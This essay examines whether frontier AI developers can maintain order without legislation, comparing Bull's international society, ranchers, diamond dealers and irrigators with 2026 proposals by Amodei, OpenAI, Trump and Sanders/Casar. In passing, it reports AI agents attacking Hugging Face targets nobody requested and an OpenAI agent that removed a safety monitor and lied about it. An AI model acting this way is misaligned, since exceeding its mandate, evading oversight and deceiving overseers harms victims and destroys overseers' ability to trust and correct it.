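None of these motives depends on a rule being law. A company could submit its models to outside testers because its engineers think it right, because a major customer insists, or because its rivals do it too. After some years, it might do so out of habit. Habit is the least reliable of these motives at present, since few of the developers' safety practices are more than a few years old.

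Reciprocity works well for rules that protect developers from one another, such as a rule against poaching secrets, but it is weaker for rules that protect outsiders. If one country raises its tariffs, another can retaliate in kind and hurt the first country's exporters. But if one developer releases an untested model and its rival does the same, both save time and the public faces two untested models. To enforce a rule that protects outsiders, a developer would need some other way to retaliate, such as refusing to share its security findings with the offender.

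C. A. W. Manning, an older member of Bull's school, put more weight on the opinion of peers. According to Wilson, he thought states often comply because some group whose judgement matters to them expects it. He also saw how such pressure fades, writing "the less your indignation, the less my self-restraint". If a developer broke a pledge and its competitors barely objected, they would all learn that breaking it had few consequences.

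### Bull's other institutions

Besides law, Bull counted the balance of power, diplomacy, the great powers and war as institutions of international society. A balance of power means that no state is strong enough to dictate to the rest. Diplomats carry messages, negotiate, gather information and reduce friction. The great powers restrain their rivalry with one another and use their power to manage the other states. War counts as an institution because states have fought to enforce the rules and preserve the balance, as well as to overturn the rules, and because they recognise rules about how to fight.

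Some of these have rough counterparts among AI developers. Three leading American companies are only months apart, which creates a kind of balance. Executives who meet at summits or sign the same statement practise a kind of diplomacy. War has no close counterpart. Bull's states could, as a last resort, use force against a member that threatened them all. Developers can sue a rival, hire away its engineers or cut off its access to their models, but none of this would reliably stop a company determined to train a dangerous system.

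The great powers are perhaps the most instructive comparison. Bull thought that their special role produced order partly because a few strong states can settle things that 150 equals could not, though he knew this was unfair. Andrew Hurrell, in a foreword to Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), adds that for Bull the role depended on whether weaker states accepted it as legitimate, and not only on strength. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could probably agree on a rule more easily than thirty developers could, but Moonshot and Z.ai would have little reason to regard it as theirs.

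### Eight tasks for any rule

Bull held that rules are effective only if someone makes, communicates, administers, interprets, enforces, legitimises, adapts and protects them. Administering a rule means doing the supporting work it needs, such as running an inspectorate. Bull counted any penalty for a breach as enforcement, even other members' refusal to keep the rule in return. Legitimising a rule means getting people to accept it as valid, which reduces the need for penalties. Protecting a rule means preserving the conditions it needs to work but cannot itself guarantee.

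In a modern state, government does most of this. Bull argued that in international society, states do it themselves through their institutions. The table applies his list to the rule imagined earlier, under which the three leading American developers agree not to train above a threshold without an outside test.

| Task | Who could do it without law | Where nobody could |
|---|---|---|
| Make | The three companies, in a joint text | Nobody could impose the rule on a developer that refuses to sign |
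| Communicate | Each company, to its staff and the public | Hardly any gap |
| Administer | A joint office that hires testers and keeps records | Nobody could get testers into a company that shuts them out |
| Interpret | A panel that the companies appoint | Nobody could make a company hand over evidence or accept a ruling against it |
| Enforce | Rivals, staff and customers, by withdrawing information, labour or business | Nobody could halt a training run already under way |
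| Legitimise | Engineers and outside scientists, by accepting the rule as sound | Nobody could consent on behalf of the public or of absent developers |
| Adapt | The companies, by a vote at fixed intervals | Nobody could keep a company from leaving when it dislikes the new version |
| Protect | Company leaders, by defending the rule to investors and politicians | Nobody could hold a newcomer with enough chips to the rule |

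Most of the gaps concern a company that does not want to cooperate. While all three companies are willing, they can do nearly everything on the list faster than a legislature could. They are in a similar position to states that change their law only by consent. Wilson calls that procedure clumsy, and it gives a determined minority a good deal of protection.

Even with willing companies, interpretation is harder than the table suggests, because the companies might be paying their own judges. Wilson notes that international courts depend on the governments they judge for their budgets and survival, which gives judges a reason to be cautious. A panel funded by three developers would feel this pressure more strongly, since ruling against one of them could lose it a third of its income. The companies could reduce the problem by paying several years' fees in advance into a fund they did not control,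 though they would probably need an enforceable contract to protect the money.

A statute's clearest advantage is legitimacy. Hurrell credits Bull with the realist habit of exposing people who claim to speak for the whole world while serving particular interests. If three market leaders announced a limit on training in the name of humanity, they would invite that suspicion, since the limit might also hold back their competitors. Particular interests can capture an elected legislature too, but the legislature has a better claim to speak for people who do not work in AI.

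### Why governments choose informal agreements

Governments can make treaties but often choose informal agreements instead. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that they do so because informal agreements are quicker to reach, easier to change and less visible, and don't require ratification.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows most of these advantages. The United States and the Soviet Union settled it in under two weeks, largely by exchanging messages. The Soviets agreed to withdraw their missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island. President Kennedy's brother also privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, which the president wanted kept secret from his allies and the American public. A treaty would have needed a public text and a two-thirds vote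 in the Senate, and war might have broken out before the vote.

AI developers have similar reasons for informality, since a company can amend a pledge quickly. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argued that softer arrangements are especially attractive under uncertainty, because the parties can learn how a rule works before they bind themselves to it. They treated softness as a matter of degree. An agreement can be soft because it is not legally binding, because its terms are vague or because it gives no outside body the power to interpret it.

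On this view, a treaty can be quite soft. Wilson discusses what the Japanese lawyer Yasuaki Onuma calls "aspirational" treaties, such as the United Nations human rights conventions of 1966. Many governments signed these conventions without strictly observing them, but Onuma, like James, expects such commitments to influence conduct over time.

Informal agreements are less credible than treaties. Lipson thought that governments use the treaty form to show they are serious, since a public and solemn promise is embarrassing to break. They can more easily disown an informal understanding or remember it differently. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders who have never heard of a promise cannot complain when someone breaks it. A private understanding between two chief executives would therefore be quick and discreet, but it would do little to reassure anyone else, including their own safety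 staff.

When a government could sign a treaty but insists on a nonbinding statement, others may reasonably suspect that it wants to be able to back out. The same inference is less safe with AI companies, because a company that avoids signing a contract with rivals to delay a training run may be planning to cheat, or its lawyers may be worried about competition law.

In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), the law professor Kal Raustiala warned against paying too much attention to form. He distinguished an agreement's legal status from its depth, meaning how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would do anyway, and from its arrangements for monitoring and penalties. Governments trade these off. They may accept a binding treaty because it requires little of them, or promise a great deal only if the promise is not binding.

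A law that requires developers to publish a safety policy of their own design may change little, even though it is fully binding. A non-binding agreement that gave outside testers continuous access and the right to publish their findings could change much more. But it would depend on companies continuing to let the testers in, even when they have something to hide, which is when access matters most.

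### Power in place of law

Bull's own account contains a serious objection to relying on order without law. He held that respect for international law lasts only where power, and the will to use it, are spread widely enough for states to defend at least some of their rights. Hurrell writes that for Bull, without a balance of power and stable understandings among the major powers, law, international organisations and shared values would be "so many castles in the air". If law depends that much on a balance of power, custom and unwritten rules presumably depend on it at least as much. Without law, order among AI developers might therefore rest on the will of the strongest developer rather than on custom.

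The danger is greatest if one company pulls well ahead. Wilson describes how the United States, as the only superpower after the Cold War, gained unusual freedom to choose which laws to uphold. A developer with a two-year lead could treat a joint pledge much the same way. It would need little from its rivals, so their threats to withhold information or cooperation would matter less.

Bull could reply that the same is true of law. A treaty alone would not restrain a dominant state, so weaker states are not much worse off without one. Wilson adds that even a superpower faces critics at home, in the press, the opposition and the courts, and that Washington probably worries more about them than about other governments. A dominant developer would likewise have to deal with its staff, its customers and the newspapers. Such pressure varies from country to country, and Wilson thinks it is very weak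 in China.

That reply works between states but is much less persuasive within a single country. Bull noted that domestic law has a government's authority and force behind it, so the US government does not need a balance of power among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to restrain them. Bull shows that companies might keep order without a statute, but he gives them no reason to prefer that where a capable government exists.

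Law does not get rid of power. A leading company may have enough money and friends in Washington to shape the statute meant to restrain it. Bull asks whose interests the rules among states serve, and that question is just as useful for statutes.

### Old orders and new companies

Most of Bull's examples are long-established societies whose membership changed slowly. The Nuer had lived beside one another for generations, and European states had several centuries to develop the practices he described. Frontier AI developers have been competing for less than a decade, in a field where a start-up can become important within two or three years.

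An order's age matters because its members need time to develop shared beliefs as well as habits. Hurrell observes that Bull was wary of explaining cooperation purely by calculation. People often have to believe that they belong to a common project before they can bargain over its terms, and they need roughly the same idea of what a promise is. The three leading American companies have some of this common ground, since their senior staff speak the same professional language and many of them signed the same statement in July. They have far fewer such ties with the developers in China.

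Informal rules can form faster than the older examples suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies until 1945 and became rivals soon after, with opposed ideologies and little trust. By the mid-1960s each had learned roughly where the other would not tolerate interference, and both took care to keep their soldiers from fighting each other. Reaching that point took about twenty years and several dangerous crises. There were also only two main players, each knew who the other was, and neither could be replaced by a newcomer with a better idea.

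Some scholars doubt the strength of Bull's evidence. Hall (2012), in *Taming the Anarchical Society*, does not think Bull's theory still stands up to scrutiny. Wilson reports the complaint that Bull's school stressed the importance of law without identifying how, or how much, it changes behaviour. He answers that the school sought a general understanding of the society of states, which evidence can neither prove nor disprove. That may be a fair defence of a work of political theory, but it is little help in predicting what a handful of companies will do. A few good cases are enough to support Bull's claim that order without law is possible, but his cases are little guide to how likely such order is among AI developers.

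Bull also worried about societies that grow too fast or claim too much agreement. Humphreys notes that Bull thought expansion beyond Europe and the revolt against Western dominance had both weakened international society. According to Wilson, Bull believed that when states act on a consensus that does not exist, they fail to establish ambitious new rules and also damage the more modest rules they already have. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement despite his doubts about deliberate pacing. If other signatories presented the statement as an industry agreement to slow down, he and others with similar doubts might hesitate to sign the next one, even if its only request were a warning when a model escapes.

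## What developers, officials and critics argued in 2026

Sawyer, Schulman and Amodei all signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, but its signatories disagreed about who should create the means of slowing down together. Amodei wanted Congress to pass a statute, while Schulman wanted developers to work out the mechanisms first. President Trump trusted the companies to police themselves, and two progressive members of Congress wanted to ban the most advanced systems. The dispute was mainly about what a law would add to the promises the companies were already making.

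### Amodei's two essays

Amodei asked for legislation before he asked for a slowdown. In June he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also complained that legislation moves very slowly compared with AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet,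 a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of that time. Current models give them plenty to study, so he thought an extra year or two would now be well worth having.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would embed outside evaluators, with continuing, employee-like access, to check that it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A company can admit evaluators without any new law, and Anthropic committed to doing so on its own. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of agreement among rivals are legally difficult and would need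 government support. Governments would have to handle any coordination with China.

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, focuses much more on legislation. Its five principles, set out in the table, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and on a hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

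| Principle | What a developer would have to do | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a new frontier model before training and internal use as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents | See sensitive material that the company need not publish |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by a government agency or a tester it licenses | Block release, or even internal training and use, by a defined procedure |
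| Embedded evaluators | Give independent assessors access close to an employee's | Rely on the assessors' findings |
| Waiting period | Wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Extend the wait |
| Pacing by capability | Meet safety and security standards that rise with the model's abilities | Stop training or deployment if the model falls short |

A company can pledge to do nearly everything in the middle column, but pledges cannot create most of the powers in the right-hand column, because three companies cannot give an official authority over a fourth that has not agreed to it. Anthropic, for example, could not impose even its own 14-day wait on Google. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

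Amodei wanted federal law to set minimum standards that individual states could exceed. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules. Thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He still opposed a halt, which he considered infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

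### The lowest dike

Amodei's case for a statute depends on his belief that one careless company could endanger everyone. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Jack Hirshleifer illustrated it in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) with an island called Anarchia, where each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are.

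If each developer is 95 percent likely to keep a voluntary rule for a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is about 86 percent with three developers and 60 percent with ten. A group made up almost entirely of reliable companies can therefore still be unsafe. A trade association that sets quality standards can usually tolerate a few cheats, because the cheats' customers bear most of the harm.

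Amodei wants a statute because he thinks all frontier developers need to comply and are unlikely to do so voluntarily. He could still accept everything Bull wrote about societies without a government, because his argument does not require law to be a condition of order. If every capable developer kept its pledges out of conviction or habit, his argument for a legal mandate would be much weaker.

Hirshleifer's island also suggests a reply to Amodei. Volunteers may do fairly well there, because anyone who builds a dike too low floods their own land as well as their neighbours', so citizens with similar land have good reason to match one another. Cooperation becomes harder if some citizens care much less about floods or can make money by leaving a gap. Frontier developers seem to differ in this way. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has played down the danger of runaway AI, according to Associated Press'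 *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026), while Amodei thinks it could be catastrophic within a year or so. A company that considers the danger small and the profit large has much less reason to match other developers' precautions.

An American statute would not bind developers in China. If they are six to 12 months behind, as Amodei believes, they could reach a dangerous level of capability about a year after American companies had slowed down to deal with it. He therefore supports diplomacy and tighter controls on chips as well as domestic legislation. A statute could still reduce the danger by leaving fewer companies free to ignore the rules, and it could give researchers time to find defences before Chinese models reached that level.

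### OpenAI's shared standards

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human intelligence. Altman and Brockman warned that a system vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

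Altman and Brockman said they were making serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They cited OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They asked for shared standards but never mentioned legislation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. They conceded that applying the standards would take some judgement, but did not say who would exercise it.

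OpenAI had been more definite in June. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, describes its proposal that the most capable models undergo mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The centre would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks. Such a law would partly address the complaint that OpenAI does not know what its rivals are doing. Unlike Amodei's statute, it would not stop a rival whose evaluation results were alarming.

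### Letting developers go first

Schulman preferred mechanisms that developers design themselves. One practical argument for this, which may or may not have been his, is that developers know best what they can measure, and a legislature that acts too early may write the wrong measure into law. On this view, a statute is mainly useful later, to extend a working practice to companies that have not adopted it.

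Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit to a common limit on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour much better. One milestone might be a successor to the present monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's main dataset GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68.

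Pachocki also listed the weaknesses of his measure. Developers test on different data, so a score of 0.70 at one company may not mean the same at another. Longer reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and still build something dangerous. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores, which come from its private code. Engineers from several companies could probably solve some of these problems faster than a congressional committee. Congress would be unwise to write 0.70 into a statute now.

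Some scholars favour many overlapping arrangements over a single authority. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) that cities, companies and regions should not wait for a global treaty. They could start cutting emissions immediately, learn from one another and build trust, although she admitted that some would take advantage of others' efforts. On AI, Cihon, Maas and Kemp, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), saw advantages in a well-designed central body but thought that locking in a bad one could be worse than having several.

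Ostrom's approach suits climate policy better than AI in one respect, because every tonne of carbon a city avoids emitting helps a little, whatever other cities do. Some AI safety work also helps regardless of what others do, such as publishing a better method for detecting deception. Restraint in training may not, if Amodei is right that a single uncontrolled swarm could do enormous damage. Twenty excellent local arrangements would then give little protection from a developer outside all of them. Overlapping arrangements therefore look more useful for sharing research than for holding back a training run.

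Developers may also have less time to experiment than cities did. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) quotes David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading position on OpenAI's safety team, as saying that weeks now separate one generation of models from the next. That pace is also an argument against relying on a slow legislature, though Robinson said that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law".

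### Self-policing and the FBI

President Trump expressed the most confidence in the companies. After a lunch with their executives on 29 September, he said they "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called the voluntary accord that he and six executives had signed "morally binding", and said that the Department of Justice and the FBI already provided regulation automatically. The accord left open the possibility that its steps would later become law.

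One argument for self-policing is that executives have strong reasons to be careful. A disaster could ruin the company that caused it and, if the worst warnings are right, kill the executives and their families. But these reasons don't make every company careful enough. A company's leader may sincerely underestimate the danger of its product. The leader may also believe that a rival will build the same thing anyway, so holding back would lose the market without making anyone safer.

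Competition with China is another argument against delay. David Sacks warned that every month counts, which implies that even a short delay matters. Trump, however, told the United Nations in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If he is right, American companies can undergo some mandatory testing without losing the lead. If the lead is as short as Sacks thinks, the case against delay is stronger, but so is the pressure on each company to skimp on safety.

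Existing law covers part of the problem. Prosecutors can charge someone who tells a model to break into a computer. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without authorisation, so it is harder to apply when the model broke in without instructions. Police and prosecutors also mostly act after a crime, and do not normally inspect a training run that has not yet hurt anyone.

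Victims can also sue. The legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits deter harm best when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and work badly when the damage would be more than the company could pay or when victims are unlikely to sue. AI developers know more than officials about their own models, which favours liability. But few could pay for a botnet that did several hundred billion dollars' damage. Even Anthropic, with a stock market value of about $1.5 trillion, might be unable to pay, because much of that value would probably disappear before the case reached court. Amodei's combination of liability and regulation makes sense for this reason.

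### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

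They begin their case for law with promises they say AI companies have broken. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to hold back if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. OpenAI paused some of its training later that month, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run, so the claim is now too sweeping. Casar could reasonably answer that each company still decided for itself when to pause and for how long. He has said that no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk.

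Critics also doubt whether officials could judge each model's safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes an essay by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so companies might carry on dangerously with official approval. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

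A ban also has a measurement problem, because someone must decide which systems it covers. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release refers to AI that exceeds human performance in most domains. Lawyers could argue that the summary's wording already covers some models on sale. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive people. In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. Read literally, the ban might therefore apply immediately to products that millions of people use. Its sponsors may want that, but Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI.

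A ban needs law more than any of the other proposals do, and American law alone would not be enough. If superintelligence could destroy humanity, one successful project in any country would defeat the ban's purpose. The bill therefore directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause until there is such an agreement.

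The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help AI legislation in general, but Trump can veto a ban, and it is unlikely to win the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Casar was still promoting the bill on 30 November, when he answered Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

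### Rules that only the rich can afford

Opponents of Amodei's plan suspect him of wanting a law that would protect Anthropic from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then use them to shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air says many likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and the movement around it. Its claim that Anthropic and its associates directly control all these institutions goes much further than such ties would justify. The conflict of interest is still worth taking seriously, and a statute could reduce it by barring evaluators from taking money from the companies they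 assess.

The rules would not apply to a company like Argil, because Amodei limits them to developers at or near the frontier. California's SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties in a similar way, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that wanted to catch up with Anthropic would eventually come under the rules, but by then it would be spending so much on chips that testing would probably be a small part of its budget.

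Not all of Amodei's principles would help the incumbents. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, since it has the best model and loses most by not using it for research. Its competitors could keep learning from models it had already released. Security standards are more likely to shut out competitors. If the law required every frontier developer to protect its model weights from theft, a company could hardly publish those weights for anyone to download. The requirement might be a sensible precaution, but it would also remove a cheap alternative to Claude.

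A rule can serve both the public and the company that asks for it. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from them. If Anthropic would profit from a rule, that is a good reason to examine the details, but it does not show that the rule is bad.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, fears that Anthropic will quietly prevent a strict law, whereas Le Pogam fears that it will get one. Bullock agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but says that the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October that contained none of them. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent danger of catastrophe. Amodei has promised to make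 passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes to test that promise by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

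## Private groups that keep order without courts, and how AI developers compare

Bull's theory is about states, whereas frontier AI developers are companies, most of them in countries with functioning courts. In that respect they are more like ranchers, diamond dealers and irrigators, who could take their disputes to a judge but have often preferred to settle them privately. Three classic studies explain how such groups do this.

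### Stray cattle in Shasta County

The economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would reach the same efficient arrangement whichever of them the law favoured. The law professor Robert Ellickson chose Shasta County in northern California to test this. The elected county board there could change the rule on who paid for such damage. A cattle owner had to pay for accidental trespass on unfenced land in areas designated "closed range", but not in "open range".

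*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986), an article that became part of Ellickson's book *Order Without Law* (1991), draws on 73 interviews with landowners, judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and officials. Ellickson checked their accounts against court files and aerial photographs. Only 28 of the interviewees owned land in the area, and he did not pick them at random, so his evidence is better on how neighbours settled disputes than on how often disputes arose.

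The legal rule made no difference to how neighbours settled disputes over stray cattle. Nearly everyone thought a rancher should control his animals, whether the range was open or closed. Victims put up with small losses and telephoned the owner to fetch his cattle. Neighbours also depended on one another for fences, water and fire-fighting, and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man lost several hundred dollars' worth of hay to another's cattle and turned down compensation, partly because he preferred to have the rancher in his debt. In most years, nobody in the county sued over stray livestock.

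Neighbours first gossiped about careless cattle owners. If that failed, they might drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot the animals. Killing the cattle was a crime, but six landowners readily told Ellickson they had threatened to do it. Order in Shasta County therefore depended partly on people breaking the law.

Informal pressure worked badly against a rancher Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, who let large herds roam and did not care what people thought of him. Residents complained to the cattlemen's association, without success. Its president later explained that Ellis had not been in the county very long, though he had lived there for ten years. One neighbour then sued, received $400 from Ellis's insurer, and campaigned to close the range. A county supervisor told Ellis that he would support the closure unless Ellis built three miles of fence.

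Caplan (1992), reviewing *Order Without Law*, summed up its thesis as the claim that law is unnecessary for order. The dispute with Ellis supports a narrower claim, that neighbours can do without law as long as they care about one another's good opinion.

### Diamonds on credit

New York diamond dealers traditionally seal a sale with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche* (luck and blessing), and often give the buyer 30 or 60 days to pay. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, used the rules of the New York Diamond Dealers Club, court cases and dealers' explanations to find out why dealers trust one another with valuable goods. Court was unattractive because a case could take three years, judges were reluctant to compensate for lost profits, and a public trial would expose business that dealers wanted to keep secret.

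The club had 2,000 members, who handled about 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. They all agreed to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators. If the loser paid promptly, the case stayed secret. If he hadn't paid within ten working days, the club posted his picture with the decision and told the other exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. The arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them, because an expelled dealer had nothing to lose by suing the club.

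Bernstein's *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001) describes a similar private system among American cotton traders, which had lasted since the mid-1800s. Bernstein found that its members could also be forgiving. A trader might refuse to deal with an offender for a set period, or spread a little gossip, before cooperating again.

The diamond club had less power over people the market still trusted. In the early 1980s, it expelled Martin Rapaport, who had not broken any contracts. The official reason was that he had insulted the trade in the press, but Bernstein thinks the club expelled him for publishing a price list that other dealers opposed. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, the Federal Trade Commission investigated the club for restraint of trade, and the club eventually took him back. He later became one of its arbitrators.

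The dealers' system still had some legal backing. New York courts held members to their agreement to arbitrate and could turn an award into an enforceable judgment. Dealers rarely needed this, because a public hearing would have badly damaged the loser's reputation.

Diamond dealers also had help from their community. Orthodox Jews had long dominated the trade, and a rabbinical court could ban a defaulter from Jewish communal life. In *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, Richman (2006) argues that the trade relies on family businesses and a close community because diamonds are so valuable and easy to hide that selling them on credit is risky. Bernstein thought that close ties might be necessary to start such a system but not to keep it going, since dealers increasingly relied on information technology to check reputations.

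### Dams and water

Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, which many people share and can easily overuse. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that users were trapped in this overuse and that someone outside the group had to impose a solution. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared cases that other researchers had documented, including groups that had looked after a resource for centuries and groups that had failed.

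Farmers in Alicante, Spain, could read on a noticeboard outside the tavern how much water each had received and who had bought more at auction. In the northern Philippines, a federation of nine irrigation societies maintained a 100-metre dam made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroyed it every rainy season, sometimes three or four times. Members gave an average of about 39 days of unpaid labour a year and turned up about 94 percent of the time. Each work team had its own section of the dam and could see the others' progress. Absentees owed fines, and in five of the nine societies they paid all of them.

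Ostrom found eight design principles in arrangements that had lasted:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious breaches.
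- Members have a cheap local way to settle disputes.
- The government does not stop users from organising themselves.
- In large systems, small groups operate within larger ones.

Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* adds that these features were usually absent where such institutions failed. That contrast is better evidence than a list of successes alone, though people who already get along may find it easier to agree on monitors and fines.

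In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), Ostrom reported that some users of a shared resource will follow burdensome rules as long as they believe most others do, and will punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. In laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they made anonymous decisions without talking, but not when they could discuss it face to face. This result is evidence against Hobbes's view that words are too weak to restrain greed, at least where the stakes are small.

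### Five conditions in common

The three studies share five conditions, although the ranchers had little power to exclude anyone.

| Condition | Shasta ranchers | Diamond dealers | Philippine irrigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | Shared fences, water and fire-fighting | Regular trade, much of it on credit | Joint repairs every year |
| Good information on conduct | Gossip, and brands on stray cattle | The club's noticeboard and grapevine | Teams working within sight of one another |
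| Graduated sanctions | Gossip, then threats, then harm to the animals | Fines, then suspension, then expulsion | Fines, then suspension or expulsion |
| Power to exclude | Hardly any | Loss of access to the exchanges | Loss of land and water |
| Stable membership | Families who stayed for generations | Family firms and vetted newcomers | Inherited shares and, in some societies, vetted buyers |

Leading AI developers deal with one another repeatedly. They hire one another's engineers and sign joint statements, and Google has invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. But a diamond dealer protects his reputation because he expects to trade on it for decades. A developer may believe that the next two years will decide who wins, which would give it less reason to protect its own.

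In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that repeated dealings cannot sustain cooperation in AI development because cooperation requires patient players, an endless series of rounds and perfectly visible actions. That standard is too strict, since ranchers in Shasta County cooperated without seeing everything their neighbours did. Impatience is the more serious problem for AI. The stakes are also much higher than in Shasta County, where a rancher might feed a stray animal for months at a cost of $10 to $100. Even there, people with unusually large losses were more likely to ask for money.

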